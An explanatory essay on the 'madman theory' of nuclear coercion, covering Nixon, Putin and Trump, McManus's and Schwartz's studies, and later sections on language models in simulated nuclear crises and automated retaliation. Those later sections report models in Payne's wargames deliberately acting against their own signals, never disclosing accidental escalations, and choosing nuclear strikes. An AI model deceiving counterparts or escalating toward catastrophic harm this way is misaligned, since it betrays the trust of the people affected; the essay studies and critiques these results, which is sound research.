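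McManus gives two reasons. Western analysts doubted Putin would attack a nuclear-armed alliance, and many of them thought he would threaten other countries next if he won in Ukraine. She told Chakraborty that his reputation for madness had also faded because he got bogged down in the war and still did not use nuclear weapons.

Western caution may never have depended on Putin's reputation for irrationality. In October 2022 President Biden warned that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Days later he told CNN he thought Putin was a rational actor who had badly miscalculated. A sane leader who is losing a war on his own border may take great risks, and fighting between Russia and NATO could have escalated by accident. Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" therefore explains the caution at least as well as the madman theory.

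### Trump's threats in 2025 and 2026

Trump has promoted his own unpredictability more openly than Nixon did. During his 2024 campaign, he said he would not need force to stop a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because Xi Jinping respected him and knew he was crazy. His vice president, JD Vance, has said he is certain that this unpredictability benefited the United States. The columnist Shadi Hamid argued that Trump's unpredictability pressured Israel into accepting a ceasefire in Gaza in January 2025.

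McManus agrees that the strategy might deter China or Russia from attacking their neighbours if Trump can seem unrestrained without seeming unhinged. Latham also thinks some ambiguity about Taiwan is useful, but earlier American presidents maintained the same ambiguity for decades without being thought mad.

In January 2026 American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an overnight raid. According to MS NOW's *Trump's 'madman' approach to allies is a catastrophe for the U.S.*, Trump's officials took this as proof that he could carry out his most improbable threats. The raid probably made other governments take Trump more seriously. But the United States could attack Venezuela at little risk, so a sane president could have made the same threat and carried it out.

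Trump then refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and announced tariffs on European countries that opposed him. Latham wrote later that month that the threats had strained NATO without making anyone comply. He added that India had responded to tariff threats by strengthening ties with China.

Trump made his most extreme threats during the war against Iran. According to Newsit's *Η επικίνδυνη κληρονομιά του Νίξον στον Τραμπ*, a Greek article on Nixon's legacy, he told Iran to open the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil, or live in hell. He also threatened to "end a whole civilisation", but in April he withdrew that threat and announced a two-week ceasefire. McManus told Chakraborty that Trump's conduct could make him look unpredictable and indifferent to the consequences of war.

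Without Iranian records, historians can't tell whether Trump's threat frightened Iran's leaders into a ceasefire or merely preceded one that both sides wanted. The ceasefire came soon after the threat, as Trump's defenders can point out, but Iran remained defiant and struck oil facilities in the Gulf states even after he announced the truce. Trump also had other reasons to stop, since by late March US fuel prices had risen sharply and he was saying he wanted the war over.

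### Why cases rarely settle the matter

Successful deterrence leaves almost no trace, so historians write about the threats that failed, and any reputation for madness looks less effective as a deterrent than it is. Most of the famous cases are also attempts at compellence, which is harder than deterrence. Nixon wanted concessions in Vietnam, Khrushchev wanted the West out of Berlin, and Trump wanted Greenland. Putin, who was mainly trying to keep NATO out of a war, did better.

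The same lack of evidence lets supporters claim successes that may never have happened. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argued that Putin did not invade Ukraine during Trump's first term because he could not be sure how Trump would respond. That may be true, since Putin seized Crimea under Barack Obama and launched the full invasion under Joe Biden. But two attacks under three presidents are too few to show a pattern, and Putin may have had other reasons for waiting until 2022.

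In October 1973 the United States put its forces on alert to stop the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East, and no troops went. Burr and Kimball describe this as another use of the madman strategy, this time by Kissinger. But Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the crisis, later recalled that Soviet leaders had not intended to send troops; if so, the alert was not the reason they stayed out.

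Leaders also choose when to act mad, and they are more likely to try it when ordinary threats have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting mad raises a leader's chance of success by ten percentage points in every dispute, but that leaders mostly save it for hard ones:

| | Easy disputes won | Hard disputes won | All disputes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader seems sane** | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 of 100 |
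| **Leader seems mad** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 30 of 100 |

Acting mad always helps in this example, yet anyone who only counted victories would conclude that it does harm. Nixon's failure could also mislead in this way, because no American threat of any kind had persuaded North Vietnam to give up the war.

The best evidence is what opponents wrote or said at the time, and there is little of it. Chamberlain thought Hitler half mad and gave way. In 1969 Dobrynin thought Nixon could not control himself, but the Soviet government conceded nothing on Vietnam, so convincing an opponent that he was unbalanced was not enough for Nixon to win. In 2022 Biden called Putin rational and was still careful not to fight him, so Putin may not have needed to seem unbalanced.

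## Statistical and experimental tests

A historian studying a single crisis can't find out how it would have gone with a saner leader. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing hundreds of disputes between leaders with different reputations, and by running experiments in which they invent a crisis and vary only how sane the leader seems.

McManus carried out the first large statistical test in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021. She used newspapers to measure how mad each leader seemed to other people.

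### Scoring leaders by their press

As McManus explains in her *Online Appendix to “Crazy like a Fox?”*, research assistants searched major English-language publications from 1986 to 2010 for passages in which "leader", "president" or "prime minister" appeared within five words of an adjective such as "crazy", "insane" or "irrational". They counted insults from foreign politicians but left out passages that denied a leader was mad, described only his speeches or quoted his own description of himself. For example, a 1994 Sunday Times report that some officials thought him insane counted toward Kim Il Sung's score.

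An American president gets far more coverage than the leader of a small country, so McManus divided each count by the number of articles she would expect about an average leader of that country. She didn't divide by the actual number because a leader may get extra coverage for seeming mad.

Most leaders scored zero in any given year. In her main data, about 12 percent of leaders had a slight reputation for madness and about 0.5 percent had a strong one. Leaders of democracies were more likely than others to have a slight reputation, which suggests that some of these scores reflect a free press and a noisy opposition more than fear abroad. For example, one of her sample passages, from the Irish Times in 2009, is about Georgians who had grown tired of their president's "irrational spontaneity".

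### Leaders who seem mad attract more challenges

McManus first tested general deterrence, meaning whether a leader's reputation keeps other countries from starting a confrontation with him. She used 62,384 observations, each pairing a possible challenger with a possible target in one year. For each pair, she checked whether the challenger started a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. This happened in 0.7 percent of the observations. She controlled for military strength, distance, type of government and the disputes each leader had recently started, among other things.

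Challengers challenged leaders with a reputation for madness more often than other leaders, although they would have done so less often if seeming mad deterred them. For a leader who would otherwise have a 0.7 percent chance of being challenged by a particular country in a year, the estimates in McManus's corrected tables imply that a strong reputation for madness would raise the chance to about 6 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 10 percent. A slight reputation would raise it to only about 1.1 percent.

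The result for strong reputations held in all her robustness checks. It held when she left out quotations, when she used only sources from outside the United States, and when she counted only disputes in which people died. It also held when she compared leaders with similar types of government, time in office and recent involvement in disputes.

As another check, she examined leaders whom the press called "hawkish" or "resolute". Their reputations made no detectable difference to how often others challenged them, so the extra danger seems to come with a reputation for madness rather than toughness.

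### What happens once a crisis has begun

The second test covered 759 disputes that one government had already started. McManus asked whether the target reciprocated, meaning it answered with its own threat, display or use of force. Targets did so in 42 percent of the disputes. If seeming mad helps a leader win crises, targets should have reciprocated less often against leaders with a reputation for madness.

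Target states reciprocated more often when a leader had a strong reputation for irrationality. In a dispute with an ordinary 42 percent chance of reciprocation, the estimates imply a chance of about 59 percent when the leader has such a reputation. A slight reputation had no clear effect on average.

The evidence here is much thinner than in the deterrence test. Leaders with strong reputations started only about 2 percent of the disputes, or roughly 14 cases. McManus also ran the test with the score itself instead of the two categories, but that result lost statistical significance when she dropped the six disputes with the highest scores. The effect of a strong reputation also disappeared when she averaged each leader's score over five or ten years. This test therefore provides some evidence that a strong reputation hurts a leader in a crisis, and no evidence that it helps.

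Leaders with strong reputations were also less likely to fight back when someone else started the dispute. Her estimates imply that the chance fell from 42 percent to about 22 percent, which one would not expect of people who don't care about the harm war does. This finding is also fragile, and it faded when she compared similar leaders or reserved the "strong" label for higher scores.

Reciprocation is also an imperfect measure of success. A government that doesn't answer a threat with force may have given in or may have ignored the threat. McManus's test counts both as the same outcome, although the threatener gets what he wanted only in the first case.

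### Why slight madness may help the weaker side

The result most favourable to the madman theory concerns weak countries. In McManus's corrected results, a leader's slight reputation for madness makes the target less likely to reciprocate if the leader's country has less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. Her original version had a coding error in its measure of relative military power, and correcting it changed the finding substantially.

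The table below uses her corrected estimates to work out the chance of reciprocation in a dispute where it would otherwise be 42 percent:

| Reputation of the leader who starts the dispute | His country has 20% of the combined capabilities | His country has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Slight** | 15% | 39% |
| **Strong** | 38% | 68% |

The reduction to 15 percent is large, but the estimate is rough because leaders with slight reputations started about 90 of the disputes, and their countries were the weaker side in only some of those.

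McManus explains the pattern by the assurance problem. A strong country that wins a concession can easily demand more, so its victim has little reason to trust a leader who seems mad. A weak country is less able to exploit what it gains. This fits the version of Chicken in which the driver of the smaller car has the most to gain from seeming drunk.

In the deterrence test, however, the disadvantage of seeming mad grew as the leader's own country became weaker. The leader of a weak country who has a slight reputation for madness may therefore do better in the crises he starts but also provoke more challenges from others. If so, the tactic is better suited to changing the status quo than to deterring challenges, although the theory grew out of the problem of deterrence.

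In an article about an early version of the study, McManus (2017) concluded that leaders could not often use perceived madness to great advantage.

### Reputation or behaviour?

Newspapers may call a leader mad because of the same conduct that makes other countries attack him. In McManus's data, the only clear predictors of a strong reputation for madness were how long a leader had been in office and how many disputes he had recently started. She tried to separate reputation from conduct by controlling for those disputes and using each leader's reputation score from the previous year. But a leader can alarm his neighbours without starting a dispute, for example by building missiles or arming rebels. He would then be called mad and also make enemies, even if the reputation itself had no effect.

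A few leaders also account for much of the evidence. Of the twenty observations with the most influence on the deterrence result, twelve involve Saddam Hussein. No single one of these twenty could overturn the result. McManus calculated her margin of error as if Saddam's disputes with different countries were separate pieces of evidence, but several belonged to the same confrontation, so the true margin is probably wider.

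The crisis test has a further problem, because it leaves out targets that give in before any dispute begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sane leader and a leader who seems mad each make a private demand of 100 countries:

- The sane leader gets his way with 20 countries and starts disputes with the other 80, of which 34 reciprocate, or about 42 percent.
- The leader who seems mad gets his way with 60 countries and starts disputes with the other 40, of which 24 reciprocate, or 60 percent.

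Seeming mad helped the second leader a great deal, but a researcher who saw only the disputes would conclude that it hurt him. McManus used a statistical model to test whether the way disputes arise had distorted her result, and found no sign that it had. But such a model can't recover private demands that never entered the data.

This problem can't explain away the deterrence result so easily. If frightened countries were giving in to leaders who seemed mad, they should also have been reluctant to start disputes with those leaders, but they were no less willing to do so.

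Perhaps the greatest limitation is that most of these disputes had little to do with nuclear war. By Ellsberg's arithmetic, a slight doubt about a leader's sanity matters much only when the threatened punishment is very large, and it rarely is in a border clash. McManus's results are therefore good evidence about ordinary military disputes but much weaker evidence about the catastrophic threats that interested Kahn.

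### Signing a pact with a madman

A country that fears a foreign leader can also seek a nonaggression pact, in which governments promise not to use force against each other but don't promise to help each other in a war. A later statistical study combined McManus's scores with a database of alliance treaties and found that leaders with strong reputations for madness were more likely to sign such pacts, while moderate reputations had no comparable effect. The link was weaker when the other country was far away or had more military allies.

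That pattern makes sense if neighbours are trying to protect themselves. A pact costs less than an arms build-up and provokes the other leader less than a new alliance against him. It may also buy time. Poland signed pacts with Stalin's Soviet Union in 1932 and Hitler's Germany in 1934, then sought a defence agreement with Britain in 1939.

The leader may also sign a pact to relieve his diplomatic isolation or to suggest that he is extreme about only a few things. In McManus's typology, this limited extremism is the kind of madness most likely to win concessions. North Korea signed a pact with South Korea in 1991, when the North was short of food and energy.

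These pacts show that other governments act on a leader's reputation, but they don't show that he has coerced anyone. Each side makes the same promise, and a neighbour may sign without giving up any territory or changing any policy. A signature also doesn't solve the assurance problem. Saudi Arabia signed a pact with Iraq in 1989 but joined the coalition against Saddam after Iraq invaded Kuwait the next year.

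The study also has the same difficulty as McManus's in separating reputation from behaviour. Countries tend to sign nonaggression pacts when they think a conflict is likely, and leaders who start many disputes give their neighbours good reason to expect one, whether or not they have a reputation for madness.

### Schwartz's experiments

Survey experiments avoid part of this difficulty. Researchers write a story about a crisis and randomly assign people to read different versions of it. If the versions differ only in how sane the leader seems, any systematic difference in the answers must come from that. Because the leader is fictional, he can't have earned his reputation through past aggression or acted mad only in the hardest disputes.

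Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist, ran five such experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius* (2023). He found that seeming mad gave a leader "limited advantages in coercive bargaining" with foreign adversaries, which he considered clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found. But he also found that it significantly hurt the leader at home, which could cancel some of the gains abroad.

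McManus cites a 2013 psychology study by Sinaceur and colleagues that found a similar advantage in ordinary negotiations, where negotiators could extract concessions by being emotionally inconsistent. But participants in a laboratory negotiation don't risk being attacked afterwards, so the assurance problem hardly arises.

### The penalty at home

In Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, Schwartz explains why voters dislike a leader who seems mad. They value competence, and a leader who might be crazy doesn't look competent. Nixon seems to have understood this. In 1973 he said privately that the American system throws madmen out of office, and Schwartz thinks this belief is a key reason Nixon hid from the public his own attempt to look mad.

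Disapproval at home can weaken a threat abroad, because foreign governments may doubt that an unpopular leader can carry it out or keep it up. Suppose a target's critical risk is 20 percent, meaning it does better to yield if the chance of punishment is higher than that. It thinks a sane leader would have a 10 percent chance of trying to carry out his threat. By seeming mad, the leader raises that chance to 30 percent, which would be enough to make the target yield if nothing could stop him. But if the target also sees a 40 percent chance that opposition at home would stop him, the chance of punishment is only 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent, and the target does better to resist.

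Schwartz applied the argument to Trump's 2025 tariffs, which the Yale Budget Lab had estimated could cost the average American household almost $5,000 that year. After the public and business reacted badly, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before reaching any deal. The United States then temporarily cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent without getting any specific, substantive concession. Schwartz thinks Trump's retreat may have shown foreign governments that he was less crazy than he wanted them to believe. He accepts that the tactic had some advantages, since the European Union, Vietnam and Israel had offered to lower trade barriers.

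Advisers can also undermine a leader's threats. In 2017 Trump wanted South Korea to believe that he might abandon a trade agreement at any minute. According to Schwartz, his chief economic adviser, Gary Cohn, reportedly stole the unsigned withdrawal letter from Trump's desk.

The domestic penalty matters most when a threat takes a long time to carry out. Voters can turn against a tariff after months of higher prices, but they would have no time to stop a president who ordered a nuclear strike. Before any crisis began, they could still punish him for seeming mad, which might discourage him from acting that way.

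### From survey respondents to heads of government

Schwartz surveyed members of the American public, who have little at stake when they read about a crisis. A head of government has intelligence reports and advisers, would have to live with the result, and has probably spent years watching the leader making the threat. The surveys are better evidence about the domestic penalty than about leverage abroad, because an American president needs the approval of the public that Schwartz surveyed.

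Researchers can sometimes survey officials directly. Smetana and Vranka ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States to learn whether public opinion influences their views on using nuclear weapons. This matters for Schwartz's argument because public disapproval weakens a threat only if officials heed it or foreign governments expect them to. However, officials answering a questionnaire are not facing an attack, so their answers may not show how they would act in a crisis.

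In experiments that use stories, researchers also tell participants how the leader seems, whereas a real leader has to create that impression himself. Such an experiment can therefore show that perceived madness helps without showing that a sane leader could get others to see him as mad. Part of Nixon's difficulty in 1969 was that his signals reached Moscow in a muddle, a problem that doesn't arise when participants are randomly assigned a description of the leader.

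### Do the results conflict?

McManus found that seeming mad mostly hurts leaders, while Schwartz found that it helps a little abroad. The two studies measured different things. McManus's leaders had acquired their reputations through years in office, often after starting several disputes, and their opponents could see how they had used earlier concessions. Schwartz's respondents had only a description. McManus also recorded what governments did, while Schwartz recorded what people said in surveys.

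The clearest harm in McManus's data is that leaders with strong reputations for madness attracted more challenges. Schwartz's finding about foreign adversaries concerns bargaining, so both results can be true. Their findings on bargaining also partly agree, since McManus found an advantage for some leaders with slight reputations for madness, though only on the weaker side.

The word "mad" may also have meant different things to different people. Someone who hears that a leader is erratic may expect him to fight whatever the consequences, which is a reason to give way. They may instead expect him to plan the war badly, which makes fighting him look less dangerous and standing firm more attractive. A newspaper that calls a leader "crazy" could mean either, so a score based on counting such words combines the two meanings.

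In the abstract of a 2025 talk, McManus accepted that perceived madness makes threats more credible, but said that it also makes promises of peace harder to believe, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

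## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models are computer programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. One can play a head of government for forty turns and write out reasons for every move, whereas people in survey experiments about leaders who seem mad usually answer only once. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three models against one another in simulated nuclear crises: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Gemini, which he nicknamed "The Madman", won the fewest games. He reports that it was the only model whose output explicitly referred to the "rationality of irrationality".

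### How the tournament worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side led State Alpha, which had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. The other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

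On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's 44-rung ladder. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven ran from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

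The side that chose the higher rung usually gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright. Any nuclear action also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

### The player that called itself unpredictable

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
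|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins in 12 games against the other two** | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| **Actions that matched the signal** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Opponents' ratings of its signals as "not credible"** | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| **Turns in which it described unpredictability as a strategy** | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| **Average error in forecasting the opponent, in ladder points** | 85 | 97 | 149 |

Gemini's actions went well beyond its signals 24 percent of the time and fell well short of them 26 percent of the time, so its opponents could not predict its actions by adding a fixed amount to its signals or subtracting one. Gemini wrote, "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Payne (2026) compared Gemini's play to Nixon's madman theory in *Shall we play a game?*, an essay for the college's website.

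Gemini won four of its twelve games. A player with an even chance in every game would do that badly or worse about one time in five. Gemini was also the worst forecaster of the three models and tended to expect more aggression than occurred, so it might have lost as often even with a reputation for perfect honesty.

Claude, which won most often, deceived more selectively. At low levels of the escalation ladder, it did what it had signalled 84 percent of the time. On the middle rungs, where nuclear weapons are introduced, it went further than its signal 70 percent of the time. Payne thinks opponents could not dismiss Claude's signals because it had so often kept to them. This advantage depended on there being no deadline, as Claude won all six of its games against rivals without one but only two of six with one.

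### A part written in advance

Much of what Gemini wrote about madness came from its instructions. Payne's appendix reproduces the profile given to whichever model played Premier Beta. It describes an experienced leader "known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing", prone to dramatic gestures "but ultimately calculating", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". In two of the passages Payne quotes to show deliberate irrationality, Gemini wrote about its bravado and its hidden calculation on the first turn, before it had done anything to earn a reputation. One of them repeats the words "intuitive with bravado". Another of Payne's examples comes from Claude, which was also playing Beta.

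The instructions also shaped the opponents' views. The model playing Alpha received an intelligence report that Beta's leader was "erratic", with low predictability and a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. By the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was describing Gemini as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. This description nearly copies the briefing, although Payne writes that such assessments "emerged organically".

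He replies to the general charge of priming that every model played both sides and kept its own style on each. That is a reasonable defence of his findings about how the models acted. It is a weaker defence of his findings about what they wrote, because he does not say how many of the remarks about unpredictability came from models playing Beta.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 both used the "madman" idea while playing President Alpha, whose profile calls him cautious and deliberative. After an accidental escalation, Gemini wrote that it would exploit the "madman" impression the accident had made. In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window. Beta's profile can't explain these remarks, so the models had evidently picked up the idea from their training text and could apply it without a hint.

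At least one of these accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Payne found that opponents attributed the accidents to the other leader's character, so they mistook a risk in the situation for a risk in the leader. A sane player could therefore gain a reputation for recklessness through bad luck alone. Payne does not report whether players did better after such accidents.

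### Why nobody gave way

If seeming mad gives a side bargaining power, its opponents should concede more. In this tournament, no side chose any of the eight available concessions against any opponent. The mildest action any side chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and threats as well as strikes. For actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 4 cases out of 28 (14 percent) in another. Explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that") were followed by de-escalation 27 percent of the time. But Payne gives no comparable rate for turns on which neither side took nuclear action, so these figures don't show whether nuclear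 action made de-escalation more or less likely.

Gemini made only about ten of the 285 explicit threats that Payne counted, while GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34. A leader who acts erratically without saying what he wants, or what will happen if he doesn't get it, is not using the tactic that Ellsberg described.

The rules gave a target little reason to yield. In one scenario, two states compete for mineral deposits, and whichever holds more territory on turn 15 takes everything. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a side that gives ground will lose. A side that resists and is defeated by a nuclear strike also gets 0, so punishment is no worse than complying. Ellsberg's critical risk is then 100 percent, and no amount of doubt about the opponent's sanity could make complying the better choice.

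A government in a real crisis can usually give up a province and survive, but a nuclear war might destroy it. The scoring in these games largely removed that difference. The models may still have given some weight to imaginary deaths, since they were trained on human writing about nuclear war. But the prompts made backing down look dangerous. In one, backing down would lead one ally after another to defect, and in another, defeat would end the nation's independence.

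The timing of signals was another obstacle. According to the appendix, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a warning arrived with the move it was meant to announce and could influence only later turns.

### Surprise after a reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against rivals without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Without a deadline, it mostly kept to the low rungs of the escalation ladder and signalled that it would. Opponents learned they could escalate safely, much as challengers in Kreps and Wilson's model keep entering once a defender has given way. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters judge harmless, gave the model a strong but not absolute preference for restraint, though he accepts that nobody outside the company can prove this.

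With a deadline approaching, the same model used nuclear weapons against opponents that had not predicted it. In a game against Gemini over the survival of a regime, it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only conventional operations. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had forecast only conventional operations.

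A leader who acts mad wants his opponent to expect the worst and give way before it happens. Gemini expected restraint, so fear of a nuclear strike could not have influenced its move. GPT-5.2 gained from the strike itself rather than from threatening one. Such a surprise might decide a game that ends on the next turn, but in a longer series of disputes, every opponent who heard about it would stop relying on the attacker's restraint.

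It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the change, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and some of those told the players that losing meant destruction.

### How much weight the games can bear

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence. Most combinations of models and scenario occurred only once. He released the paper as a preprint before peer review, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, one table lists eight comeback victories, while the text gives the number as twelve.

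Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened because the accident rule escalated lesser actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of its scenario. According to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In its written reasons, Gemini mentioned that its opponent had signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. This resembles Kahn's fear that a country that looks trigger-happy will provoke an attack, but the briefing's instructions also came close to an order to attack.

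The most widely repeated result, that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, counts some threats as use. Payne included every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the higher rungs are only threats against cities. One of these was the highest rung Claude reached in 10 of its 14 games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported the figure as nuclear use, as does the paper itself. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

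In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article published by the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that such abstract scenarios offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". He ran his own simulations of an American war with China over Taiwan and of a wider war that included Russia. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign. Most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or further bargaining. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to say how far the results differ from Payne's, but they suggest that a simulation's design has a large effect on how its wars end.

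### The same question, asked five times

In a much larger study with a simpler method, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight language models to recommend a course of action. They varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, such as a warning that national survival was at stake. They gave each model every version five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

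No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000, although it had escalated to at least a tactical strike in all its deadline games in Payne's study.

Part of the difference arises because one study counts games and the other counts single answers, and a small chance on each turn adds up over a long game. But GPT-5.2's rate in the benchmark is far too low for this to explain the whole difference. More of it is probably because the advisers in the benchmark had no score, no deadline at which they could lose and no opponent gaining ground from turn to turn.

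The models often answered the same prompt differently. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent the model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Since Payne seldom played the same game twice, some of what he describes as strategic personality may be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different model from the same family as his "Madman", was the most consistent of the eight, giving the same answer all five times on 72 percent of these prompts. This makes unpredictability look less like a fixed trait of Google's models, though it doesn't directly contradict Payne's result, because a model can consistently say one thing and do another.

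The country a model was advising affected its choices more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent of the time when advising the United States. The added sentences changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the variation between countries may be appropriate, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of responses, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of no first use. The models adapted their advice to their assigned role, which makes it more likely that Premier Beta's profile influenced the models' language in Payne's games.

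### Whether a machine can be frightened by a madman

Someone feigning madness needs to know whether a model responds to its opponent's character. The benchmark does not report on that, and neither do two well-known 2024 studies of older models. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that most models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern in wargames among invented nations, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne cites the study as showing that models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, but it varied the traits of the players the models were imitating, not those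 of their adversary.

Payne's games come closest to testing whether seeming irrational helps, because every model playing Alpha was told that Beta's leader was erratic. Beta won 8 of the 18 games between different models, so any advantage from that reputation was too small to show in the results. But Beta also had different forces and was always the defender, so the score can't isolate the reputation's effect.

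These studies therefore provide no evidence that feigned madness works on a machine, but they don't show that it fails either. A proper test would resemble Schwartz's survey experiments, with the briefing describing the opposing leader as erratic in half the games and cautious in the other half. The rules would have to make conceding better than being destroyed, and the opponent would have to state a demand before the model chose its move. If models conceded 20 percent of the time to a cautious leader and 30 percent of the time to an erratic one, researchers would need roughly 300 games with each briefing to have a good chance of distinguishing that difference from random variation. They would also have to repeat the test on newer models, since developers have already released stronger ones than Payne used.

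## Advanced AI as threatener, target and instrument

The models in Payne's wargames played heads of government, but an AI system could also have the much narrower job of carrying out a threat that nobody expects a human leader to carry out. Kahn designed his imaginary Doomsday Machine for this job and rejected it as uncontrollable, but the Soviet Union later built something partly like it. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe in *Out of the Loop* (2025), the system known as "Dead Hand" used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it would give launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

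### Letting a computer retaliate

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a threat is more believable when no human decides whether to carry it out. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one form of this threat Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

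They ran the experiment on two samples of the British public, in September 2023 and February 2024, and on members of parliament in October 2024. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left Putin in control:

| | First public sample (800) | Second public sample (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat** | 12 points higher | Higher | About the same (39.1% and 38.5%) |
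| **Support for defying it** | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| **Perceived chance of a launch by mistake** | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

Participants in the first sample read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that wording from the later experiments because a real system might have an override. With the new wording, the effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, although they did not think it more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, without testing either explanation, that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or may have thought backing down to a machine was easier to justify.

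The public's fear of mistakes creates an assurance problem. Suppose a victim loses 20 by complying with a threat, and 1,000 in total if a nuclear weapon hits him, whether or not he complies. If automation makes a strike 12 percentage points more likely when he defies the threat, his expected loss from defiance rises by 120. If it also makes a strike 13 percentage points more likely when he complies, his expected loss from compliance rises by about 127, so he has no more reason to give in even though he is more frightened. The first sample did become less willing to defy Russia, so these respondents probably weren't making this calculation.

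Automation also changes what the threatener risks. In an earlier example, a threatener gained 20 if his victim gave in and lost 1,000 in a war. Suppose a leader who is only bluffing succeeds half the time, for an average gain of 10, and a machine would raise his chance of success to 59 percent. Because the machine would carry out the threat if the victim refused, he can now expect 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 1,000, or about −398. He does better with the machine than by bluffing only if the victim is more than 99 percent likely to give in to it. Even if the victim is certain to give in, the machine is the better choice only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 1 percent in each crisis.

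In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Another Soviet program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike from selective data that mostly confirmed what Soviet officials already feared.

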